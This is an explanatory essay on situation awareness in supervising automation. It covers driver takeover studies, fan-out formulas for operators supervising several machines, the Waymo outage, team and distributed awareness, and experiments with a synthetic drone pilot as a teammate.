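How closely someone needs to watch a machine depends mainly on whether she could fix its mistakes afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if she arrives after the change that matters. A developer could let an agent edit a copy of a program all afternoon and look at the result once, but she would need to understand what it was doing before it sent a payment, deleted the only copy of a database or read a file of passwords. If a password leaks,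 she can change it, but she can't undo what someone has already done with it. Yet 21% of the developers in the survey often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request.

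## Regaining awareness, and watching several machines at once

A developer can often fix an agent's mistakes the next day, but a driver alerted to take over from an automated car may have only a few seconds before it reaches an obstacle. The effect of her lost awareness then depends on how quickly she can regain it. Someone who supervises several machines has to regain awareness each time she turns from one to another.

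### Hands first, understanding later

Drivers react quickly to a request to take over. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator study in which drivers looked up from another task after half a second on average, put their hands on the wheel after a second and a half, and checked their mirrors after about three seconds. Grabbing the wheel is a simple movement, and the alarm is enough to prompt it. But to understand the traffic, a driver has to find the other cars and watch them long enough to see how they are moving.

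Lu and colleagues measured how long this takes. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 63 mph). Each clip lasted 1 to 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. When the screen went black, participants rebuilt the final scene by placing cars on an overhead view of the road. They also marked each car as slower than their own, faster, or about the same speed.

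| What participants had to judge | Viewing time after which they no longer clearly improved | Distance their car covered in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Which lanes the cars were in | 3 seconds | 84 metres |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds | 196 metres |
| Where the cars were | 12 seconds | 336 metres |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | Still improving at 20 seconds | At least 560 metres |

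A driver can see a car's position at a glance but has to watch that position change to judge the car's speed. The participants' eye movements fit this explanation. At first they divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, then they looked more at the road and less often at the mirrors. Lu and colleagues think the participants located all the cars before they began to track individual ones.

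Projection requires knowing how fast other vehicles are moving. A driver who knows a car is behind her in the next lane, but not that it is gaining on her, may pull out in front of it.

The 20 seconds are not a general minimum, though. The other cars' speeds never differed from the participant's by more than 2.5 metres per second, so a car could gain at most 2.5 metres in one second and 50 metres in 20 seconds. A driver would probably notice much sooner if a car were closing at 15 metres per second, and she can ignore many of the cars that participants had to place. But she may also need longer, because the participants watched from the first frame and didn't have to steer, while a driver in an automated car may be in the middle of writing a message.

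Participants who said they had too little time did not perform significantly worse than those who said they had enough. The sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship, but the result gives little reason to rely on drivers to judge when they are ready.

A couple of extra seconds' warning can help drivers spot more hazards when they take over from an automated car. In a simulator study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, 50 people played a game on a tablet until the car warned them that they would have to drive. Those who had four seconds' warning looked at 29% of the latent hazards, which are things that could become dangerous, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. Those who had six seconds looked at 47%, still less than half.

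Driving can remain unsteady after the driver takes over. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, had 20 people answer trivia questions on an iPad in a moving simulator while the car drove itself. After taking control, the drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. Some of that delay may come from the calculations, which measured steering and lane position over running 15-second windows, so one early swerve could affect the figures for several seconds. Unsteady steering could also reflect a lack of practice or an awkward grip on the wheel, even if the driver fully understands the traffic.

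### What takeover time measures

Most studies measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Its examples range from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown.

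Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were longer when drivers held a device or did another task that made them look away from the road. Age made no consistent difference.

Drivers take over faster in urgent situations, probably because they act before they have finished looking. An emergency doesn't make the traffic any easier to understand, so takeover time doesn't seem to measure how quickly drivers regain awareness. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

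Drivers also take longer to take over when they have a longer time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment when they must be in control. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a budget of three seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those with seven seconds took 3.04. On a test track, drivers took 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert when there was no visible threat, but 17 seconds to respond to one that first asked them to prepare. The slower drivers may have been making better use of the time. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) likewise describes longer budgets as leading to slower but generally better takeovers.

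According to one review described by Zhang and colleagues, a time budget under seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds seems adequate. These figures are shorter than the 12 to 20 seconds in which Lu's participants were still improving, but participants in the two kinds of study had different tasks. A driver can stop safely behind a crashed car without knowing the speed of every vehicle around her, but she needs to know much more to change lanes in heavy traffic.

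Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis examined takeover time, not takeover quality. If drivers take three seconds on average but one in a hundred takes ten, a seven-second budget is too short for that one driver. The meta-analysis also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a change that slows the average driver by a second may delay the slowest by considerably more.

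### How many ships can one operator supervise?

The remote operator of our cargo ships has a similar task each time she turns to another ship. She has to remember which ship it is, find out what has changed since she last looked, and work out what it will do next. If this takes a minute per ship, that limits how many she can supervise.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from the observation that a more autonomous robot may leave its operator with free time, which she can use to manage other robots. To estimate how many, researchers need two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. The number of machines she can supervise,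 called fan-out (FO), is then

FO = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose each ship can run unattended for eight minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's attention. The fan-out is 8/1 + 1 = 9. Each ship takes up one minute in every nine, so nine ships fill the operator's time exactly.

That leaves her no time for a phone call, a cup of coffee or an unexpected problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, she can spend about 6.3 minutes of every nine on the ships, enough for six of them.

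Neglect time is harder to determine than it appears from the formula, because it depends on both how long the ship can safely run alone and how long the operator thinks it can. If the true figure is eight minutes but she thinks it is twelve, she will return four minutes late. If she thinks it is four, she will return twice as often as she needs to, and her fan-out drops to five. An operator who is complacent about a reliable ship may seem able to handle a large fleet until something goes wrong.

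### The cost of waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to a ship as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell identify three reasons why a machine may have to wait:

- The operator is dealing with it, but hasn't solved the problem yet. This includes the time she needs to reorient herself.
- She is busy with another machine, so this one is in a queue.
- She hasn't noticed that it needs her.

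They count the first kind of wait as part of interaction time and add the other two together as wait time (WT). The formula becomes

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

For our operator, the results are:

| Average wait before she attends to a ship | Calculation | Ships she can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/1 + 1 | 9 |
| 1 minute | 8/2 + 1 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 8/3 + 1 ≈ 3.7 | 3 |

Slow reorientation can be just as harmful. Suppose the operator normally spends 20 seconds of each one-minute interaction working out what is going on and 40 seconds solving the problem. If working it out takes 80 seconds after a long gap, her interaction time doubles to two minutes and she can supervise only five ships, even if none has to wait in a queue.

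Cummings and Mitchell could not measure reorientation separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when she understood its situation. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a display that logged what changed while an operator was dealing with an interruption. The display seemed to help people resume work better than a video replay of what they had missed.

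The revised formula counts each minute a ship waits as a minute of the operator's attention. This is reasonable for needs she hasn't noticed, but it penalises queues too heavily, because while one ship is in the queue she is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. She may be able to supervise more ships than the formula allows if short waits do no harm. But if a ship is heading for rocks, even one long wait is unacceptable, whatever her fan-out.

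The number of ships also affects the length of the queue, so a designer can't use waits measured with three ships to predict waits with nine. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula to set an upper limit on how many machines a person could control, not to predict the exact number.

### Drones that nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones that attacked targets on a timetable. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened. The planning software had four versions, each used by three people. The simplest version showed a table of times. The most automated version, at level 6 on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

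Operators spent 81.5 seconds on average dealing with a drone's problem. Drones waited an average of 35.0 seconds in a queue, but 263.7 seconds when the operator didn't notice that they needed help. These unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of the total waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the number of seconds.

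Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the most automated version, so letting the drones arm and fire by themselves didn't remove the problem.

The third version did worst in the harder sessions. To support projection, it highlighted busy periods in the coming minutes and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help immediately, and long queues built up. Cummings and Mitchell judged that these operators could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

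An important weakness of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is that it counted a wait as a loss of awareness if a drone needed help and the operator wasn't doing anything. Someone who isn't clicking may be thinking about the problem or may have decided to leave it for a moment, so the 263.7 seconds could overstate the loss of awareness. Freezing the simulation and asking operators which drones needed help, as in SAGAT, would have tested awareness more directly. The differences between versions are also uncertain because only three people used each one.

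Other experiments also suggest that people reach a limit even when the machines steer themselves. Cummings and colleagues describe one in which operators had significantly worse performance and situation awareness when supervising 16 missiles than when supervising 8 or 12. They add that air traffic control studies found a similar drop in performance above 16 aircraft, but they don't claim that this number applies everywhere. In another experiment, people under enough time pressure couldn't follow the best rule for ordering their tasks, even though the researchers had told them the rule. Operators may therefore create longer queues than the number of machines alone would cause.

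### Machines that are not alike

The fan-out formula assumes that all the machines are of one kind and that the needs of each don't depend on the others. The harbour operator in our example may have tugs and a cargo ship on the same screen. Each kind of vessel has its own limits and ways of failing, and she needs different views to understand them.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared how people monitor a self-driving car and a drone. Their 18 participants watched one simulated vehicle at a time while up to three others converged on it. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were coming from, or both. After each trial, they rated their awareness with a ten-question version of SART and rated their workload.

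Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the car. With the cameras alone, their average SART awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. SART subtracts demand, and the drone's higher demand ratings account for the whole gap. Without that term, the scores would have been 33.0 for the car and 33.3 for the drone. Participants rated their understanding lower with the drone but reported devoting more attention to it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The drone task was also harder because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions at one height for the car.

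Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest and no cameras than with the cameras alone, and their workload ratings didn't change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone can support awareness when an operator can't look at a screen. That may be right for hazards the vest can signal, but participants had to report only the number, direction and order of hazards, which is almost exactly what the vest conveyed. A supervisor also needs to notice things the vest wasn't designed to detect. The study compared participants' ratings, not the accuracy of their reports, so it can't show whether they knew more or just felt more confident.

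Participants watched only one vehicle per trial, so the study also can't show what happens when an operator switches between a car and a drone. She might need longer to reorient than when switching between two cars, because she has to recall a different mental model as well as a different situation. If so, an estimate based on average interaction times measured separately for each type would overstate how many vehicles she could handle in a mixed fleet.

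### Machines that all need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. News reports showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions, some blocking traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

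The assumption that machines need help independently of one another fails here. Waymo's statement didn't give the cars' waiting times or the number of staff on duty, so it can't be used to test the fan-out formula's numbers, but an invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose one person is responsible for 40 cars, and each car needs half a minute of help every two hours. The formula gives a fan-out of 241, and she is busy only about a sixth of the time.

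Then the lights go out, and each car needs help again ten minutes after it was last helped. Her fan-out falls to 21. She can answer two requests a minute, so helping all 40 cars once takes her 20 minutes. In that time, each car drives for ten minutes, receives help for half a minute, and waits for the other nine and a half. At any moment, nearly half the cars are stopped, waiting for help, although none has broken down and she is working as fast as she can.

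In this example, she knows that the cars need help because they have sent requests. Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost time mostly because they didn't notice when a machine needed attention, but better awareness of which cars were waiting wouldn't have given Waymo's staff more time to respond. It might have helped them choose which car to help first, such as one blocking a fire engine. A queue can also reduce awareness if it leads people to approve requests before they understand the junction, much as urgency makes drivers take over sooner.

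A company could employ enough people to handle a citywide emergency. In the invented example, it would need about twice as many as on a normal day, and they would usually have very little to do, which brings back the problems of boredom and vigilance. The company could also reduce the number of requests its cars make. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that it would now give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This lets a car run longer without human help, but it also removes some human checks in the unusual conditions for which the company had added them.

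## Team, shared and distributed awareness

Most of the operators described so far supervise their machines alone, but many operators share the work. On a busy day in our invented port, the harbour operator might direct the arriving ships while a colleague supervises the tugs. The operator needs to know each ship's speed, her colleague needs to know which tugs are ready, and both need to know when a ship will reach its berth. Researchers disagree about what makes the two of them aware as a team.

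### What each member needs to know

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, define a team as people who share a goal, have separate roles and depend on one another. They define team situation awareness (SA) as the degree to which each member has the SA that their own job requires, and shared SA as the degree to which members have the same awareness of things that more than one of them needs to know.

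If the harbour operator knows that a ship is running twenty minutes late but the tug supervisor doesn't, the supervisor will send the tugs out too early. Team SA is poor because the supervisor lacks a fact his job requires, and shared SA is poor because both of them need that fact but only the operator has it. Neither definition requires everyone to know everything. The supervisor doesn't need to know the ship's engine temperature, and telling him would only add information he has to ignore.

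When two people need to know the same thing, both may be right, one may be wrong, or both may be wrong in different ways or in the same way. Endsley and Jones consider it most dangerous when both are wrong in the same way. The two people then have no disagreement that might prompt them to check. Hitchcock's point about altitude suggests that two pilots can both be right and still differ if they measure it from different levels, although Endsley and Jones say this can't happen.

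The best argument for these definitions is that people can use them. A designer can list what each job requires a team member to know, then question each member with SAGAT to find out what they don't know. The National Academies cite five studies in which team SA predicted team performance and four in which shared SA did. But a list of supporting studies doesn't show how many others found no link.

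### Requirements, devices, mechanisms and processes

Endsley and Jones use four factors to explain how a team becomes aware. One is requirements, the information its members have to share at all three levels. The tug supervisor needs to know the ship's arrival time (level 1). He has to understand that a broken tug would force the operator to slow the ship down (level 2), and to predict that she will ask for an extra tug if the wind rises (level 3). At the higher levels, much of what he needs to know is about her job and how his work affects it.

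Devices are the means of sharing: speech and gestures, displays that several people can see, and common surroundings. Two people in one room hear the same alarm and see each other frown, but they lose most of this if they work in different buildings. The form of a message matters too. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) studied twenty teams flying a simulated drone, ten of which talked over an intercom and ten of which typed. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. Shorter delays were associated with better performance, although the typing teams did not perform significantly worse overall than the teams that talked.

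The mechanisms for sharing awareness are chiefly shared mental models, which let people draw the same conclusion from the same facts without discussing them. This may be why, in a study that Endsley and Jones cite, the better aircrews talked to each other less often. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter pilot whose crewmate operates the radar. The pilot doesn't have to understand the radar in detail, but he should know when it can't show something his crewmate needs, so that he can supply that information himself.

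Stout and colleagues also describe a 1952 study in which B-29 bomber crews whose members knew more about one another's duties received better ratings. The knowledge may have helped them, or good crews may simply have learned more about each other's duties. Endsley and Jones argue that team members' mental models need to overlap only where one person's actions affect another's work. This is their reply to the objection that a team gains little from having several people if they all think alike.

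Processes are the habits team members use to check and pass on what they know. Endsley and Jones describe an exercise in which teams had to find a series of objects, carry out a simulated bombing mission and reach a meeting point in time. The organisers gave each member slightly different instructions and set traps that a team could avoid by pooling those instructions. Teams that watched a video of the mission beforehand did very well as long as events followed the video, but they were far more likely than the other teams to fall into the traps.

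The more effective teams stopped at each step to check that everyone understood the situation the same way, and they questioned their own assumptions. In the less effective teams, members kept quiet about information that contradicted the group, or followed one confident person who was wrong. Endsley and Jones don't give the number of teams, and people notice good habits more easily in a team they know succeeded.

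### A score for shared awareness

Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, tried to turn shared SA into a number. They take a stricter view than Endsley and Jones, and hold that two people don't truly share awareness unless they are also right. Their measure starts with the share of questions each person answers correctly, p₁ and p₂, and compares the two:

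similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂).

The similarity is 1 if both people score equally well and 0 if either gets nothing right. Suppose four ships are due this afternoon. We stop a simulation and ask the harbour operator and the tug supervisor how many are coming. The operator says four and the supervisor says two. We then ask each of them for details of the ships they mentioned.

| Question about each ship | Her share correct | His share correct | Similarity |
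|---|---|---|---|
| When will it arrive? | 4 of 4 (1.00) | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 0.67 |
| How many tugs does it need? | 1 of 4 (0.25) | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 0.40 |
| Which berth is it going to? | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 1.00 |

The average similarity is 0.69. Saner and colleagues then correct for errors in the number of ships. Her error is 0 and his is 0.5, because he missed half of them. The shared error is the square root of the sum of the squares:

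√(0² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

Multiplying the average by one minus the shared error gives 0.69 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.34. (Saner and colleagues multiply by the "inverse" of the shared error, which presumably means one minus it, since dividing by the error would reward mistakes.)

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the formula, which compares how accurate people are without checking whether they are right about the same things. She may know the berths of the first two ships and he may know the berth of the third. Their similarity is then perfect, even though there is no ship whose berth they both know. Two people who each answer one question in ten correctly would also get a similarity of 1.

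This seems to have affected the results. Saner and colleagues tested 17 people in a military training exercise in which four groups coordinated simulated rescues. After the correction, individual awareness averaged 0.21, but shared awareness between pairs averaged 0.40. If sharing a fact meant that both people had it right, the average for pairs couldn't be higher than the average for individuals.

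Saner and colleagues found that, overall, awareness was less well shared among people close to the group that was supposed to coordinate the others. They had expected the opposite. Perhaps this happened because information passed directly between the other groups. Pairs in which both people had done rescue work shared more awareness, which fits the idea of shared mental models. But only three participants had done such work, so this finding is based on three of the 136 pairs.

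### Awareness outside anyone's head

Endsley and Jones say that awareness exists only in human minds, so team SA refers to the awareness of several individuals. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues instead argue that distributed SA belongs to the whole system of people and tools, whose parts hold different but compatible pieces. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) describes the similar idea of distributed cognition as placing thought in people together with their tools, procedures and surroundings.

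The distributed account suits the way people work. The harbour operator may not remember which tug is due for maintenance, because she can check the schedule on the wall. She would get no credit on SAGAT for being able to look it up. The account also draws attention to how information moves, or fails to move, between the schedule, the computer and the people. Its weakness is that the information helps only if a person or machine uses it at the right time.

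In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, first published in 2006, Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2017) assess a team's awareness by what the team does. They ask whether every member needs to be aware of a change, or whether the team's awareness arises as members interact. Their measure, coordinated awareness of situations by teams (CAST), is designed for settings such as a military command with hundreds or thousands of people, where nobody could know everything.

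In this approach, researchers introduce an unexpected problem, called a roadblock, and see whether the team notices and deals with it. For example, they might cut the link between two members of a three-person drone crew. The team has coped if the third member notices and relays their messages. Only the people needed to solve the problem have to know about it. This tests something SAGAT can miss, because a person who can't answer a SAGAT question alone may find out by asking a colleague.

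If awareness is defined as the team's coordinated response, it can't also explain why the team responded well. Flach criticized the same circularity in accident investigations. Researchers can avoid some of it by recording who noticed the problem, and when, separately from whether the team solved it. If they record only success or failure, they are measuring performance on a small extra task.

To test team SA, a roadblock also has to disrupt the team's work noticeably. In one of their drone experiments, Cooke and colleagues didn't report team SA because the teams that typed their messages had hardly noticed the broken communication links. People who don't expect an immediate reply may have no reason to think anything is wrong.

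### Three test cases

In the first case, everyone shares the same wrong picture. Stout and colleagues attribute the Eastern 401 crash to the crew's failure to recognise that the autopilot had disengaged. Team SA was poor because the pilots lacked a fact they needed. Shared SA was high by Endsley and Jones's definition, because the pilots agreed, but absent by Saner and colleagues' stricter one. On the distributed account, the correct information was available on the altimeter, but nobody used it in time. The crew would fail on CAST because they did not coordinate a response.

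In the second case, the ship berths safely although nobody on the team knows everything. The harbour operator doesn't know how much fuel the tugs have, the tug supervisor doesn't know the ship's visibility limit, and neither knows the depth of water at the berth, which a computer checks. Team SA may have been perfect, because each person knew what their own job required, although people sometimes offer such cases as evidence for distributed SA.

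On the distributed account, the computer's check of the depth is part of the system's awareness, but on Endsley and Jones's account, it is something the two people don't need to know. Leaving it out is fine while the computer has the right depth. If the computer has the wrong depth, a list of what each person needs to know may not reveal the gap. Researchers also have to write that list beforehand. If they decide after a success that people needed to know only what they knew, they can never find poor team SA in a team that succeeds.

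In the third case, one team member has a fact that another needs. The harbour operator learns from the ship's computer that one of the fittings for a tow line is cracked. She doesn't tell the tug supervisor, who is about to attach a tug to that fitting. Team SA is poor because he lacks a fact he needs. But shared SA covers only what they both need to know, so if her own job doesn't require this fact, their shared SA could be perfect when the fitting breaks off.

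A simple inventory of the system would show that it contained the information. Supporters of distributed SA would correctly reply that the information had to reach the supervisor, but this again raises the question of what each person needs to know. CAST might miss the problem if the supervisor happened to choose the other fitting.

Team SA therefore gives the clearest answer in all three cases, provided someone has worked out the requirements properly. It doesn't explain why the operator kept the information to herself. Studying how the team communicates is a better way to find that out.

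### When one member is a machine

Suppose software takes over the tug supervisor's job, planning the tugs' movements and exchanging messages with the harbour operator. The National Academies expect mismatches between people and machines in such a team, because they have different sensors and probably different mental models. For example, the software measures the pull on each tow line to the kilogram. The operator sees the ship on camera and hears that the captain of a passing ferry sounds worried.

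The operator and the software also have no common training. Endsley and Jones think people build shared mental models by training together, having similar experiences and talking before the work begins. The operator may have spent ten years in the port, while the software learned from recordings of thousands of berthings. They might agree about every ordinary arrival and still react differently to an unusual one.

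The National Academies describe three models that both sides have to keep up to date. In the port, they might include the following:

| Model of | What the operator needs to know | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The software is moving the tugs, but she has to approve each tow | She has just changed the ship's berth |
| The teammate | The software underestimates gusts from the west | She is on the telephone and hasn't read its last message |
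| Itself or herself | She is tired and has started to miss things | One of its wind sensors has failed |

Software will have difficulty detecting whether an operator is tired or distracted. Midwood proposes that researchers test a system that would estimate a fighter pilot's condition from body signals and behaviour, but warns that a measure such as heart rate can reflect several processes. For example, an operator's heart might race because she is overloaded or because she has just run up the stairs.

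The National Academies note that some researchers call shared SA "common ground", a term from the study of conversation, where it usually has the stronger meaning that both people know something and each knows that the other knows it. Even if the operator and the software have both detected a gust, the operator may waste time sending a warning if she doesn't know that the software has detected it. The National Academies add that some researchers have found common ground hard to apply, with few ways to measure it.

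Researchers also disagree about whether a machine can have situation awareness. Endsley and Jones's definition excludes machines because it places awareness only in human minds. But the National Academies say that both people and AI systems will need awareness of the world, themselves and others. They add that a machine's "self-awareness" means only that it tracks its own performance and abilities, not that it is conscious.

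The second usage is more helpful for designing a team. We could ask the software the kinds of question used to test a person in SAGAT: how strong the wind is, whether it is too strong for the tugs, and whether it will be in an hour. Correct answers would show that the software has the information its job requires, but not that it experiences anything. Nor would they show that it can use the information in an unfamiliar situation, which is also true of a person's correct answers.

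Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that autonomous systems can't generate shared awareness with people. They give three reasons: the systems have too few possible responses to match the variety of situations they meet, they can't reason about what would have happened if events had gone differently, and they have no equivalent of pain or pleasure to signal that something is going badly or well.

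Humr and colleagues make a conceptual argument and treat shared SA and team SA as the same thing. Even if all three claims are true, it isn't clear that a machine needs pain or pleasure to agree with the operator about when a ship will arrive. The first two claims are more relevant to unusual events, when a teammate has to work out what a strange reading means. But they are about what particular machines can do, so better machines could make them false.

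### A synthetic pilot joins two people

Cooke and colleagues studied a team that included a machine, using a simulation in which three members fly a drone to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot where the next target is and what limits apply there, the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. The team can do well only if each member gives the others the information they need in time.

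The researchers first studied what people expect of a machine. They gave each of twenty teams a human pilot in another room but told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. The two groups performed almost identically. Members of the teams told that the pilot was synthetic made more suggestions in some missions, reported a lower workload by the last mission and liked the pilot better. When asked afterwards, 90% of them said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question may have prompted that answer.

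The main experiment used a synthetic pilot, a program that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a theory of human thinking. There were three types of team, with ten teams of each type. Two members of every team were ordinary participants, and the pilot was the program, another inexperienced participant, or a researcher who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, starting each one with 1,000 points and losing points for mistakes.

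| Pilot | Average team score | Efficiency at each target | Team SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 398 | Highest | Highest |
| Synthetic pilot | 293 | Lowest | Same as with a novice |
| Human novice | 249 | In between | Same as with the synthetic pilot |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) concludes that teams with a synthetic pilot performed as well overall as all-human teams of novices. The difference in performance (293 versus 249) was not statistically significant, but with only ten teams of each type, this is weak evidence that they performed equally well. The teams with the synthetic pilot also got worse from the first mission to the last.

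The comparison also makes the program look better than it was. In four missions, or 8% of its total, the program stopped interacting with its teammates even when they sent clear messages on time, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. Participants also had to write to it using a template, because it couldn't understand the full range of ordinary messages. Large language models could now remove most of that difficulty, but they might still fail to volunteer information when a teammate needs it.

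Failure to volunteer information seems to have been the larger problem. In earlier test runs with simple programs as teammates, the synthetic pilot averaged 889 points for its own part of the task, compared with 767 for human pilots in the experiment. With two people on its team, it scored lower than either kind of human pilot. Teams with the synthetic pilot also sent more messages asking for information than offering it. In the previous experiment, team members increasingly told each other their status without being asked as they gained experience.

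The researchers measured team SA by whether teams overcame roadblocks, so the equal results don't show that the synthetic pilot was as aware as a human novice. Its two human teammates may have noticed the problems and worked around the pilot. To measure the synthetic pilot's own awareness, the researchers would have had to question it and check its answers, as in SAGAT.

The researcher's success is perhaps the more useful result, because one member improved the whole team's performance by asking for the right information and passing it on in time. But the researcher was also a more experienced pilot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coordination from that of flying skill.

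Later work gives a less favourable picture of machines as teammates. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), a review, reports that teams with a synthetic member score significantly lower on CAST and find it harder to reorganise when something new happens. In the main experiment, however, teams with a synthetic pilot scored lower on the CAST-style measure only when compared with teams that had an expert pilot, a researcher. Further analysis of the teams' communication found more rigid patterns with the synthetic pilot. Teams with the expert pilot were more flexible but still orderly, and the all-human teams of novices were the least stable.

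The same research group later tested how teams cope with failures, over ten missions in two sessions a week or two apart. This time a person secretly played the synthetic pilot. Teams got better at overcoming failures of the ordinary automation but worse at overcoming those of the supposed synthetic pilot, and they dealt poorly with simulated cyber-attacks. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) also had a person play the machine in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, which studied how trust relates to offering information before anyone asks for it.

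These later experiments aren't full replications. Having a person play the machine teammate lets researchers control exactly how it behaves and when it fails, so they can study how people respond. But a real machine may fail in ways nobody would have thought to script.

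## Why awareness is harder to keep at the boundary between teams

The synthetic pilot and its two human teammates had only one drone to fly between them. In our port, the remote operator supervises the ship and the harbour operator supervises the tugs, so each of them needs to know something about machines that the other is responsible for. That could allow a loss of awareness to spread from one team to the next:

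1. Each operator knows her own machines imperfectly.
2. She knows the other team's machines mainly through what its operator tells her or what a display shows her.
3. To act safely at the boundary, she has to predict what both teams' machines will do.
4. So when one operator loses awareness of her machines, the other operator loses some awareness too.

If this argument is right, automating one team's work can harm another team whose own equipment hasn't changed.

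Premise 1 is only that operators' knowledge is imperfect, which pilots' mode errors and developers' unread code both support. To show that automation makes the boundary more dangerous, we would also have to assume that automation lowers awareness, and experiments conflict on that. If automation raises awareness instead, the same argument implies that it makes the boundary safer. For example, a remote operator who is freed to study the weather may warn the harbour operator of fog earlier.

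Whether premise 2 holds depends on the equipment. The harbour operator can see an arriving ship on radar without asking anyone. Radar shows the ship's position and speed, but not that its computer is holding a fixed heading or plans to pass behind the ferry. The harbour operator can therefore perceive the ship directly but needs help to understand and predict it. The remote operator isn't on board either and depends heavily on the ship's systems, as Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025). Her reports to the harbour operator are therefore at best second-hand.

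Premise 3 is too strong for many crossings. If the ship stops at the line and waits, the harbour operator needs to know little more than where it is. Endsley and Jones expect separate teams to need less shared knowledge than members of one team, because separate teams have more independent goals. But when a tug comes alongside a moving ship, the harbour operator has to predict what both vessels will do, and the ship may still be following the remote operator's settings.

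A loss of awareness can spread from one team to another, but the second team can also catch the first team's errors. The harbour operator may ask why a ship that should be slowing down is still doing 12 knots, and the question may alert the remote operator to a problem she had missed. The argument doesn't establish whether the second team inherits errors more often than it catches them.

### The arithmetic of passing on a fact

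Some invented numbers show how losses could build up. Suppose the ship's computer is holding a fixed heading, and the harbour operator needs to know this. The remote operator has to notice it and pass it on, and the harbour operator has to understand the message. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the fact crosses the boundary with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

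The remote operator also needs a fact from the harbour operator, for example that one of the tugs has lost an engine. The probability that both facts cross the boundary between the teams is 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose automation reduces an operator's chance of noticing a fact about her own machines from 90% to 70%:

| Who notices less | Ship's fact crosses | Tugs' fact crosses | Both cross |
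|---|---|---|---|
| Neither operator | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Remote operator only | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Both operators | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

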